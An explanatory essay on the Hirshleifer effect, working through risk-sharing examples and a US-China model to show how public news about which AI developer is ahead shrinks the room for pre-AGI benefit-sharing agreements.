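# The Hirshleifer effect among AI rivals: how public news about who is ahead removes the chance to share risk

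## Why insurance between rivals needs shared uncertainty

The Hirshleifer effect, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971, is the loss of gains from sharing risk when an outcome, or news about it, becomes public before the parties have traded. People who dislike risk can gain by insuring one another against an event, but only while they are still uncertain about it. The effect matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies and states are competing to build far more capable systems, and none of them knows who will end up ahead. Each may prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a gamble on winning most of them. News that makes the winner easier to predict gives the favourite less reason to agree to share the gains.

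Ordinary insurance also depends on neither side knowing whether the loss will happen. Before a fire, a homeowner can pay a small premium to avoid a small chance of a ruinous loss, and the insurer can afford the payout because few of the houses it covers will burn. After the fire, the loss is certain, so any insurer would charge at least as much as the payout. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) opens with the same comparison, using lightning instead of fire. The paper discusses agreements that rivals might sign before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

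Knowledge of the loss rules out insurance, but an event can happen long before anyone knows what it will cost. After a fire killed 85 people at the MGM Grand hotel in Las Vegas in November 1980, the hotel bought $170 million of cover for that same fire, at a premium of $35 million. Nobody yet knew how large the bill would be or when it would come due. According to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM Grand to Get $76 Million for Fire Claims* (1985), the 28 insurers expected to profit if payments to the victims turned out low, or if a slow settlement gave them years to invest the premium. Similarly, under Britain's *Marine Insurance Act 1906* (1906), a policy written "lost or not lost" can cover a ship that has already sunk, unless the owner knew of the loss when the contract was made and the insurer did not.

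### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In 1738 the mathematician Bernoulli gave the example of a very poor man who finds a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000. He thought a rich man might judge the same ticket differently.

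The usual explanation for risk aversion is that each additional ducat is worth less to a person than the one before. Economists describe this with a utility function, u, which assigns a number to each amount according to how much the person values it. For a risk-averse person, u rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that pays *a* with probability *q* and *b* otherwise has expected utility *q* × u(*a*) + (1 − *q*) × u(*b*).

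The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as the gamble, so its utility equals the gamble's expected utility. It is also the lowest price at which the person should sell. If the poor man is right to take 9,000 ducats for his ticket, his certainty equivalent is no higher than 9,000. The gap between his certainty equivalent and the ticket's average payout of 10,000 makes insurance possible, because someone who minds the risk less can buy the ticket at a price that suits them both.

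Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of the four main challenges to it. The argument here needs only the weaker claim that the parties would accept less than the average payoff in exchange for certainty.

### Two parties who pool their holdings

Two risk-averse parties can insure each other without an outside insurer. In an example from an appendix to the Forethought paper, parties A and B face two equally likely states. In State 1, A holds 100 units of a resource and B holds 25. In State 2, the holdings are reversed. Each party's utility is the square root of what it holds, so 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give a utility of 5.

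| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no deal | 100 | 25 | 7.5 |
| B, no deal | 25 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Each party, even split | 62.5 | 62.5 | about 7.91 |

Without a deal, each party's expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 5, or 7.5. If they agree beforehand to split the total of 125 evenly, each holds 62.5 units in either state and has a utility of about 7.91, the square root of 62.5. Both are better off, although the total has not grown and neither party's average holding has changed.

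Each party's certainty equivalent, the sure amount with a utility of 7.5, is 7.5 squared, or 56.25 units. The two certainty equivalents total 112.5 of the 125 units, leaving a surplus of 12.5 units that the parties can divide as they like. The acceptable divisions, which give each party at least its certainty equivalent, therefore range from 56.25 to 68.75 units for A, with B taking the rest.

Forethought's calculation stops at the even split, but it can be extended to show the effect of news. Suppose someone announces State 1 before A and B have signed anything. A now knows that it will hold 100 units, so its certainty equivalent is 100. It would lose 37.5 units in an even split and get nothing in return, so it refuses. B would gladly pool, but it has only 25 units and nothing to offer that A lacks. The certainty equivalents now add up to exactly 125, so pooling creates no surplus, and the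 only division both accept is the one they would have without a deal. Announcing State 2 would have the same result with the parties reversed.

Announcing the state before the contract is signed lowers each party's expected utility from about 7.91 to 7.5. Each would give up as much as 6.25 units of the resource (the difference between 62.5 and 56.25) to keep the state secret until both had signed. This willingness to give up resources for secrecy is the core of Hirshleifer's argument, which holds only under certain conditions. One condition, which this example meets, is that neither A nor B can use the news to produce more.

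News can reduce the gains from sharing risk even when it leaves the outcome uncertain. If a report raises the chance of State 1 from 50% to 80%, A's expected utility rises to 9 and its certainty equivalent to 81 units, while B's certainty equivalent falls to 36. The surplus shrinks from 12.5 units to 8. A deal is still possible, but A would now reject an even split because it needs at least 81 of the 125 units.

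The example is an extreme case because one party's good luck is always the other's bad luck. Forethought points out that pooling helps risk-averse parties whenever their fortunes do not move perfectly together. But the benefit depends on their attitudes to risk. If A and B valued every unit equally, each would have a certainty equivalent of 62.5, pooling would create no surplus, and they would lose nothing from the announcement.

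### From pooling to a sharing deal

A sharing deal fixes how rivals will divide the gains from advanced AI, whoever turns out to lead. A deal between companies might commit the winner to give the others part of its profits or some of its shares. A deal between states might also cover territory, security and access to the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, describes a deal in which the United States and China would each promise that, if it reached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

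Each party compares the deal with the gamble it faces without one, in which it could win most of the gains or get almost nothing. The gamble is this stark if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of most future resources. If progress instead leaves several rivals with large shares, each has less risk to insure against.

A deal can suit both sides even when the odds are uneven. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a risk-averse state that would rather have a guaranteed 20% of everything than a 20% chance of controlling everything. Its rival, if also risk-averse, would rather have the other 80% guaranteed than take the gamble. Two risk-averse parties therefore both prefer a split in proportion to their odds, as long as each has some chance of winning. Once one side is sure to win, a proportional split gives the other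 side nothing.

A sharing deal needs the consent of every rival, because any of them can refuse and take its chances in the race instead. With two rivals, one refusal prevents the deal. With three, two could sign without the third, but they would be insured only against each other, and the third might still win and leave both with almost nothing. A government could perhaps compel companies under its own laws to share, but no authority can compel the United States and China to do so.

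The case for such deals depends on the rivals being risk-averse about their shares. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argued that most actors are, because additional wealth quickly loses value to them. Since nobody is sure when, where or by whom advanced AI will be created, they concluded that an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains would benefit actors generally. They made a similar argument about power: most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is plausible for individuals, but less obviously true of a company whose owners want the largest possible return or a leader with an ideology to spread. Either may value twice the resources twice as much.

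Investors can also insure themselves to some extent by holding shares in several competitors, which would reduce the need for a sharing deal. Bostrom and colleagues saw limits to this. Some private companies and national economies are not open to outside investors, a firm or country may be too heavily committed to one industry to hedge, and technology may change faster than investors can adjust their holdings. States have the fewest alternatives, since they can't buy a stake in another country's military power.

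Besides insuring themselves, rivals may settle to avoid the costs of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described two parties who can agree on a division of $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum, so it is worth $30 on average. Even parties who do not mind risk should both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If news raised one side's chance of victory to 80%, fighting would be worth $60 to the favourite and nothing to the other. The favourite would demand more, but a wide range of divisions would still be better for both than fighting, because settling would still save $40 in costs. Fearon added that risk aversion widens the range, and that two risk-averse parties would have a range of acceptable settlements even if fighting were free. Conclusive news removes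 only this last part of the gain, which comes from avoiding risk. If a race between AI developers is costly or dangerous, rivals may still have a reason to settle after the winner is clear, though on much worse terms for the loser.

A deal signed before the news must also be enforceable afterward. In the pooling example, A has to hand over 37.5 units once State 1 arrives, when it would rather keep them. The MGM Grand's insurers refused to pay after the hotel settled with the victims sooner than they had hoped, and the hotel recovered its money only after more than two years of litigation. Rival states have no court to enforce their deals. Forethought considered several substitutes, including balanced growth under mutual inspection and AI systems built to enforce the terms against their own makers, and was unsure whether any would work. If none would, signing early protects nobody, because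 the winner can break the deal later just as it could have refused to sign at the start.

### News about the winner

Three kinds of news could change the odds before rivals reach a deal. Capability evaluations, which are structured tests of AI systems, let outsiders compare the rivals' systems on the same tasks. Leaked results can reveal how well an unreleased system performs, or that a promising line of research has failed. Visible construction of data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI, gives rivals an indication of who will have the most computing power in a year or two.

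All three are better evidence of who is ahead, or soon will be, than of who will win. The odds of winning, *p*, are the probability that a given rival ends up ahead if there is no deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on treaties to restrain AI development, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the incentives to sign may depend on the size of this gap. But the size of the gap doesn't determine *p* by itself. If the decisive systems are a few months away, a seven-month lead may be worth a great deal. If they are ten years away, the follower has time to copy the leader's methods or build more data centres, and *p* may be close to even. An evaluation that confirms a lead everyone already knew about doesn't change *p* or the acceptable divisions, while a modest result that nobody expected could change both.

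It also matters who learns the news. A public signal is news that every party sees and knows the others see, such as a published evaluation. Private information is what one party knows about its own position and the others do not, such as the test scores of an unreleased system. Either can prevent a deal, but in different ways. If State 1 becomes public, A refuses to pool and B understands why. If A alone learns the state, it will accept an even split only in State 2, when it is about to hold 25 units. B should therefore take A's consent as a sign of State 2 and refuse. The marine rule addresses this problem by withdrawing cover from an owner who knew of the loss when the insurer did not.

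Public news can help when the parties start with different estimates. In Fearon's example, if each side is sure it would win the fight, each values fighting at $80 and will accept no less, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. A public test of strength that corrected one side's estimate would make a settlement possible. In the pooling example, A and B hold the same odds from the start, so there is no disagreement for news to correct. They have something to trade only because neither knows the state.

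## Hirshleifer's 1971 argument and the conditions it needs

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* appeared in the *American Economic Review* in September 1971 and was mainly about inventors. Economists generally believed that private firms did too little research, because an inventor captures only part of the benefit of a new idea. Hirshleifer described an incentive to do more. Whoever learns something first can trade on it at other people's expense, and the profit may be large even if the knowledge is useless to society. He gave the example of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, largely without success, to enforce the patent. Whitney could instead have speculated in cotton or cotton land, since he knew before anyone else that cotton would become cheaper to process.

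The claim that people would pay to suppress news takes up little more than a paragraph of the article. It rests on a model of perfect markets, in which trading costs nothing and everyone knows the prices at which others will trade. People are uncertain only about how much they will own and what their investments will yield.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn anyway, such as next year's weather, so it gives its owner only a head start. Discovery is knowledge that stays hidden until somebody looks for it, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of π.

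To illustrate discovery, Hirshleifer imagined an alloy with a melting point so high that it would make thermonuclear power extremely cheap. Whether such an alloy is possible is not a matter of chance, but people who do not know the answer can still assign it a probability. An investor deciding whether to build a factory that needs cheap power cares about the probability that somebody will make the alloy in time, which is lower than the probability that it is possible at all. For the investor, good news about the alloy works much like good news about the weather, in that prices move when it arrives and whoever hears it early can profit.

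A race to build advanced AI involves both foreknowledge and discovery. An early report of who won is foreknowledge, because all the rivals will eventually learn the result anyway. Finding out whether a new training method works is a discovery, and a rival that makes one may also reveal who is likely to win.

### The corn example

The article's main example is an economy with one good, corn, and two dates. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year everyone will have 200 units if state *a* occurs and 80 units if state *b* occurs, and everyone gives state *a* a probability of 0.6 and state *b* a probability of 0.4. Nobody can store corn, but people can trade claims, which are promises to deliver a unit of corn next year if a particular state occurs. Each person's expected utility is

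U = ln(*c*₀) + 0.6 × ln(*c*ₐ) + 0.4 × ln(*c*ᵦ),

where *c*₀ is the corn the person eats now, and *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ are what the person will eat next year in states *a* and *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, makes people risk-averse. With the holdings above, expected utility is 4.6052 + 0.6 × 5.2983 + 0.4 × 4.3820, or 9.5370.

Since everyone is identical, prices settle at the level where nobody wants to trade. A claim on state *a* costs 0.3 units of current corn and a claim on state *b* costs 0.5. State *b* is less likely, but corn will be so scarce in it that a claim is worth more. At these prices each person's wealth is 200 units of current corn: the 100 in hand, 60 for the claims on state *a* and 40 for the claims on state *b*.

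Suppose one person secretly learns that state *a* will occur. They sell 80 claims on state *b*, which only they know to be worthless, for 40 units of current corn, and use the corn to buy 133.3 more claims on state *a*. A bolder person would put all 200 units of their wealth into claims on state *a*, publish the news, and sell some of the claims after their price had risen from 0.3 to 0.5. The table shows what each person eats now and next year, and their expected utility before anyone knows what the news will be.

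| | If state *a* occurs | If state *b* occurs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the state in advance | 100 now, 200 later | 100 now, 80 later | 9.5370 |
| Everyone learns the state in advance | 100 now, 200 later | 100 now, 80 later | 9.5370 |
| One person learns it secretly | 100 now, 333.3 later | 100 now, 200 later | 10.2100 |
| One person learns it secretly and speculates | 166.7 now, 333.3 later | 250 now, 200 later | 10.8830 |

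Even without speculating, a person should be willing to give up to 57 of their 200 units of wealth for the secret. The economy gains nothing, because the amount of corn does not change and the informed person's profit comes from whoever took the other side of the trade. Hirshleifer compared spending on such knowledge to mining gold in order to have more money. Prices adjust, and the larger quantity of money buys the same goods as the smaller one did.

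Public news neither helps nor harms anyone in this example. If everyone learns that state *a* will occur, the price of claims on it rises to 0.5, the price of claims on state *b* falls to zero, and everyone eats what they would have eaten without the news. The Hirshleifer effect is therefore absent from the best-known figures in the article. Hirshleifer's *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (1967), an earlier version, contained the same example and considered only identical people. It ended by suggesting that subsidizing industrial espionage might be wise, since spies help spread information that others have paid to find.

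### When people would pay for silence

Identical people cannot insure one another, because a bad harvest hits them all equally. In the fifth section of the 1971 article, Hirshleifer let people's holdings differ and supposed that the news came out before anybody had traded. News of state *a* then enriches people who hold many claims on it and impoverishes people who hold mostly claims on state *b*. Nobody knows beforehand which state will be announced, so the prospect of news adds a second risk to the risk of a bad harvest. He concluded that risk-averse people would rather not have the news, and that together they would pay an outsider who knew the state to keep quiet until they had traded.

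The article gives no figures for this case, but a small change to the corn example provides them. Suppose half the people are type X and half are type Y, with the same beliefs and utility function as before. Both types have 100 units now. X will have 300 units in state *a* and 20 in state *b*, while Y will have 100 in state *a* and 140 in state *b*. The averages are still 200 and 80, so prices are still 0.3 and 0.5. If they trade before any news, X gives Y 100 claims on state *a* in return for 60 claims on state *b*. Each side of the trade is worth 30 units of current corn, and both types end up with 200 units in state *a* and 80 in state *b*.

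| | If state *a* occurs | If state *b* occurs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, trading before the news | 100 now, 200 later | 100 now, 80 later | 9.5370 |
| X, trading after the news | 125 now, 250 later | 62.5 now, 50 later | 9.4288 |
| Y, trading after the news | 75 now, 150 later | 137.5 now, 110 later | 9.4465 |

After the news, X and Y still exchange current corn for future corn, but they can no longer exchange claims on one state for claims on the other, because everyone knows which one is worthless. Both types lose on average. To prevent the announcement, X would give up about 5% of all its corn, current and future, and Y about 4%.

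The average person in this economy has the same holdings as the identical people in the original example and, like them, would be indifferent to the news. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved more generally that if an economy as a whole trades like a single person who owns all its wealth, better information makes everyone in it worse off, even though that imaginary person would be indifferent. An analyst who studied only the average person, or only the total gains from AI, would miss the loss.

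The harm depends on whether the news comes out before or after people trade. Hirshleifer also considered the case in which people trade before the news and can trade again afterward. X and Y have then already exchanged their claims when the news arrives, so it enriches neither at the other's expense, and neither would pay to stop it. He thought this order was more realistic because trading is continuous and market prices already reflect what the public knows. That describes a stock exchange fairly well, but AI rivals have no market in which they continuously trade claims on the future, so those without a sharing deal still hold what they started with, like X and Y before their exchange.

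A later theorem supports Hirshleifer's view of news that arrives after trade. As *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) recounts, Milgrom and Stokey showed in 1982 that if traders start with the same beliefs and have already exhausted the gains from trade, new information will not lead them to another trade that they all want. A signed risk-sharing deal would be safe from news in this sense, provided the parties cannot leave it.

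If the parties can leave the arrangement, even news unrelated to who is ahead may do damage. Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg (2009), in *Policy announcements and welfare*, studied people whose incomes vary from one period to the next and who share them voluntarily. Those with high incomes this period share only because they are promised help in the next. In the simplest example, the government is equally likely to take everybody's income next period or to take nothing. If people hear in advance that it will take everything, the promise of future help is worthless, and those with high incomes keep what they have. If they hear that it will take nothing, they share more than they would without the news. The gain in the good case is smaller than the loss in the bad one, so people are better off on average if the government says nothing beforehand. The tax hits everyone equally and nobody could have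 insured against it, yet news of it still disrupts the sharing of other risks. With fully enforceable contracts, the announcement would have no such effect.

### Useful news and differing beliefs

Hirshleifer qualified the argument for silence in two ways. The more familiar qualification is that people can often use news to produce more. He let everyone in the corn economy invest one unit of current corn to receive 2.5 units next year, but only in one state, which they have to choose in advance. At the original prices, 2.5 claims on state *b* are worth 1.25 units of current corn and 2.5 claims on state *a* only 0.75, so everyone invests for state *b* and gets nothing from the investment if state *a* occurs. If public news revealed state *a* before they invested, everyone would choose that state, and each person would have 202.5 units next year instead of 200.

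Secret news would not have this benefit. Someone who alone knew that state *a* was coming would still invest for state *b*, because other people would keep paying 1.25 units for the claims. In terms of expected utility, the secret is worth about 90 times as much to its owner as public news is to the average person. Hirshleifer inferred that people have far too strong a reason to acquire secrets, and that society benefits only when those secrets become public.

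Where holdings differ, the gain from better investment must be weighed against the lost insurance. If X and Y also had this investment opportunity, better investment would make up for less than a tenth of what they lose when the news comes before they trade, so they would still prefer no news. But this result depends entirely on the numbers, because investing one unit out of 100 leaves little room for improvement. If the news could save a whole harvest, both types would want it.

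The other qualification is that people who disagree may both want the announcement. If one person has bet on state *a* and another on state *b*, and each is confident of being right, both look forward to the announcement and may even pay for it. Hirshleifer illustrated this with a horse race, which he treated as research into which horse is fastest. Suppose the race costs $100 to run and the knowledge is worth $5 to society, for instance because it helps breeders. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from bets, which is not enough to pay for the race. Two such owners, each sure of their own horse, can split the cost and both expect a profit, so they will hold the race even though it costs $95 more than the knowledge is worth to society.

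Hirshleifer thought this appetite for news was probably more important than the aversion to it. This matters for AI because the heads of rival companies and states may each be convinced that they will win. They would then welcome public comparisons of their systems, and might pay for more of them than are useful.

People who agree at first may still disagree about what a piece of news means. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Alice and Bob each hold 5 units in all three possible states, so they face no risk. After a public report that they interpret differently, both prefer a bet that leaves Alice with 5.30 units in one state and 4.81 in the other two. They give up full insurance to speculate against each other. An ambiguous evaluation could have a similar result if each side's experts read it as evidence for their own side.

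### When some risks cannot be traded

The argument so far has assumed complete markets, in which people can trade a separate claim on every possible state. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, describe the standard result that if markets are complete and people start out uninformed, a public signal before trade impairs risk sharing and cannot improve welfare. They mention a related result by Campbell (2004) that fits sharing deals more closely because it does not depend on market prices. Campbell considered arrangements that each party would still accept after hearing the news. For every such arrangement under better information, there is one under worse information that all the parties would have preferred beforehand.

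Even with complete markets, there can be an exception when people have not thought of some possible states. *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* gives examples in which public information makes some of these people better off at the expense of others.

Real contracts rarely cover every possibility. When markets are incomplete in this way, news can help everyone, because people who know more about the state can choose better trades from the few available. Gottardi and Rahi call this benefit the Blackwell effect, after the statistician David Blackwell. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) also used the name in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*. To separate the Blackwell effect from the Hirshleifer effect, Gottardi and Rahi constructed an example with two people, four equally likely states and only two assets to trade.

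In their example two independent risks, α and β, shift wealth between the two people without changing the total:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the first person | −α + β | −α − β | +α − β | +α + β |
| Effect on the second person | +α − β | +α + β | −α + β | −α − β |

They can insure each other against most of the α risk by buying one asset and selling the other. But they cannot insure against the β risk at all, because that would take one trade in states 1 and 2 and the opposite trade in states 3 and 4, and they do not know which pair they are in.

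Suppose a public signal reveals which pair it is. The α risk is now settled, so nobody will insure it. But the two people also know which way to trade against the β risk, and can remove it completely. Each person's expected utility changes by

(*k*/2) × [β² − (1 − Δ) × α²],

where *k* measures how quickly extra wealth loses value to them, and Δ is the fraction of the possible gain from sharing the α risk that they could not achieve even before the news. With α = 10, β = 5 and Δ = 0.2, the term in square brackets is 25 − 80, or −55, and both people are worse off. If β were 10 as well, it would be 100 − 80, and both would be better off.

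A signal that revealed the β risk instead would never hurt them. They could not insure against β, so they lose nothing when it becomes known, and knowing it lets them insure fully against α. Gottardi and Rahi also proved that in almost every economy with enough possible states relative to the number of assets and people, some change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off.

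The harm that news does to AI rivals therefore depends on which risk it resolves. Rivals could insure one another against losing the race by agreeing to share the gains, so news about who will win, like news about α, removes a chance to trade. News about how much wealth advanced AI will create does less harm to the extent that it changes every rival's prospects equally, because they could not have insured one another against that risk.

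People can also protect themselves without trading. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) compared this self-insurance with insurance through a market in *The Two Faces of Information*. Everyone in their model owns some capital of unknown productivity. They can sell part of it to other people, who reduce their own risk by buying a little from everybody, or they can keep it and adjust how much they work. Contracts that pay out according to productivity are impossible because courts would not enforce them or could not verify the facts.

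If nobody knows how productive each person's capital is, all of it sells at a price based on the average, and sellers get rid of their risk. Public information ends this trade by making each price reflect the capital's true productivity. Selling then no longer protects owners of poor capital, and buyers also deduct the cost of adapting it to their own use. However, everyone also learns how productive their own work will be and can plan accordingly. Gaballo and Ordoñez found that the information makes people worse off on balance if capital is important in production and easy for others to use, while labour is either less important or hard to adjust. The result also requires people to be more risk-averse than those in the corn example. Less risk-averse people would not have sold their capital, so they have no market insurance to lose.

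A country that learns it is falling behind in AI can take similar steps on its own, such as building more data centres or seeking allies. If those steps protect it well, early news may be worth more than the risk-sharing deal it can no longer get. If it can do little alone, losing the deal is more serious.

### What has to be true of AI rivals

Applying the argument to AI requires rivals who are risk-averse about their shares and who do well in different outcomes. A race with one winner easily meets the second condition, because news that favours one side counts against the other. An accident that would hurt all rivals equally doesn't meet it, so news about the accident removes no chance for them to insure each other. Risk aversion is harder to establish. Forethought simply assumes it for the United States and China. In its main example, each country's utility is logarithmic in the resources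 it controls, as in the corn example.

The rivals also need roughly the same beliefs about who will win. Forethought assumes that both powers agree on the odds, and its deals do not rely on disagreement. Agreement on the odds may be the least realistic assumption. If rivals are overconfident, as in Fearon's example, news that corrects them could help them reach a deal. Better public signals can also improve risk sharing when people already have precise private information, as Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017) found in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*.

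The effect requires that the rivals have not already signed a binding deal to share risk, since that deal would still insure them after news about the winner came out. It also requires that a deal be enforceable enough to be worth signing. If the rivals could never have relied on a deal, they lose nothing when news makes it impossible.

Finally, the insurance that the news destroys must be worth at least as much as the news's other benefits. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because an evaluation that shows which company is ahead may also show that its system is dangerous. In the corn economy, news increased output by only a few units of corn, too little to compensate X and Y. A test result that prevented a serious accident could easily be worth more to every rival than a sharing deal.

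## A model of two AI powers: how news narrows the acceptable divisions

Forethought applies the calculation from the pooling example to the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Both agree that the United States will win with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*.

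Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what it controls, so 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units a utility of 1, and 10,000 units a utility of 4. Going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A country with these preferences cares much more about not losing nearly everything than about getting all of the future instead of half.

The American gamble has an expected utility of *p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or 4*p*. The sure amount with that utility, the American certainty equivalent, is 10⁴ᵖ units. China's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. At even odds both expected utilities are 2, so each country would accept anything above 100 units, a hundredth of the total. Subtracting both minimums from the total gives the surplus:

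S(*p*) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

The table gives Forethought's surplus figures, with the minimums that the formulas imply and an added row for 80%.

| American odds of winning | Least the United States accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus | Do both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
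| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

The range of acceptable divisions narrows almost entirely because the favourite insists on a larger share. China's minimum is already tiny at even odds, so it can fall by less than 100 units. The American minimum rises slowly at first and then steeply. The United States would still accept 16% of the total with an 80% chance of winning, but its minimum more than doubles as that chance rises from 90% to 99%.

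An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which has a utility of 3.70. The United States refuses it once 4*p* is greater than 3.70, which happens just above 92%. China refuses it when the American odds are below about 8%. Outside those limits the countries can still agree, but only on unequal terms. Some deal exists at any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, so inconclusive news makes the set of acceptable divisions smaller without emptying it. (Strictly, this requires a total of 10,001 units, the winner's 10,000 plus the loser's 1. Forethought rounds the total to 10,000, which matters only when one side is more than 99.99% sure to win.)

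### Why news lowers the surplus on average

Forethought's argument that the surplus tends to shrink over time has two steps, the first of which concerns beliefs. If both countries update their odds rationally on the same news, they cannot expect the news to move *p* in a particular direction, because they would already have adjusted *p* to reflect that expectation. Today's *p* must therefore equal the probability-weighted average of its possible values tomorrow, which makes it a martingale.

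The other step concerns the shape of the surplus. Plotted against *p*, it is an arch that peaks at even odds and falls ever more steeply towards both ends. Its second derivative,

S″(*p*) = −16 × (ln 10)² × (10⁴ᵖ + 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾),

is negative everywhere, which makes the function concave. For a concave function, a move in one direction always costs more than an equal move in the other direction gains. By Jensen's inequality, the general statement of this fact, the average surplus after any public signal is no larger than the surplus today, and it is smaller if the signal can change *p* at all.

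News of a setback for the leader may still make a deal easier, but a test that could bring such news could also bring the opposite. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and a test is about to move that to either 95% or 50%. The average must stay at 80%, so 95% must be twice as likely as 50%. The surplus therefore has a two-in-three chance of shrinking from 8,409 to 3,688, if the result is 95%, and a one-in-three chance of growing to 9,800, if it is 50%. The average surplus after the test is about 5,726, which is less than the 8,409 available before it.

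The same reasoning appears in the theory of persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who chooses what evidence to produce for someone else and must report it honestly. They proved that a sender whose payoff is concave in the other person's beliefs does best by producing no evidence. A mediator who wanted to maximize the surplus from a deal between two AI powers would have such a payoff, and should prefer no test before the deal.

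If a mediator cares only about getting an even split, the mediator's payoff jumps at 92% instead of curving smoothly, because the countries either accept an even split or refuse it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has such a jump. A judge believes there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

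A similar design could make an even split between the two powers possible. Suppose the United States has a 95% chance of winning and therefore refuses an even split. A test that proves an American victory in about 39% of the cases where one is coming, and otherwise proves nothing, would produce no proof 62.5% of the time. The American chance of winning would then be 92%, and the United States would accept an even split. The average surplus would fall from 3,688 to about 3,257, because no deal would be possible when the test did prove an American victory. Whether to publish such a test depends on whether the mediator values equal terms more than the lost surplus.

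### Two tests at even odds

Suppose the two countries are equally likely to win, and somebody publishes a test that identifies the eventual winner correctly 90% of the time, whichever country that is. The test is equally likely to favour either side, and the favoured country's chance of winning rises to 90%. The surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016. Both countries would still accept an even split, because the favourite needs only 3,981 units.

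With a test that is right 95% of the time, the surplus falls to 3,688 and the favourite needs 6,310 units. Whichever way the test turns out, the favourite refuses an even split, although both countries would have accepted one before the test. If the test were five percentage points less accurate, an even split would still be possible.

The fall in the surplus overstates the harm. After either test, the countries can still sign a deal that divides all 10,000 units. The surplus is smaller because the favourite could do better by refusing, which raises the minimum it will accept. The harm is that, before the test, the countries can't be sure what the terms will be. The last column below, which extends Forethought's model, measures this loss. It assumes that the countries sign after the test and divide the surplus equally, and gives the guaranteed amount that each country, before the test, would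 value as highly as that uncertain deal.

| Accuracy of the test | Surplus after it | Value to each country beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 3,688 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 879 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

The 90% test cuts the surplus by 39%, but each country would give up only about 8% of its 5,000 units to avoid it. If both saw an equal split as the obvious deal and kept to it whenever both could accept it, they would lose nothing from the 90% test. Most of the damage comes from tests that nearly establish who is ahead. In this model, withholding every minor result until a deal was signed would protect very little.

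### How much the states dislike risk

These results depend on the logarithm, which makes both countries extremely cautious. The next table varies that assumption. Except for the logarithmic row, its figures are additions to Forethought's model.

| Attitude of both countries | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Favourite refuses an even split above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92% |
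| Square-root utility | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| Every unit worth the same, racing is free | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Every unit worth the same, racing costs each side 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60% |
| Both prefer gambles (utility is the square of the amount) | None | None | No even split at any odds |

With square-root utility, which the earlier pooling example used, the countries are still risk-averse, but much less so. The surplus at even odds is half as large, and a 75% accurate test is enough to rule out an even split. Nobody has measured how a state values a share of the post-AGI world, so we can't infer much from the 92% limit about how much news a real negotiation could withstand.

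Countries that value every unit equally may still want to avoid the cost of the race, as in Fearon's example of the $100. In his general model, a side that wins with probability *p* and has a cost *c* of fighting accepts any share above *p* − *c*. Its rival accepts any division that leaves the first side less than *p* plus the rival's own cost. If each side's cost is 10%, the American share can lie between 40% and 60% at even odds, and between 70% and 90% when the US has an 80% chance of winning. News moves this range without narrowing it, but near certainty the top of the range passes 100%. At a 95% chance it would reach 105%, so China would have to add something it already owns to use the whole range.

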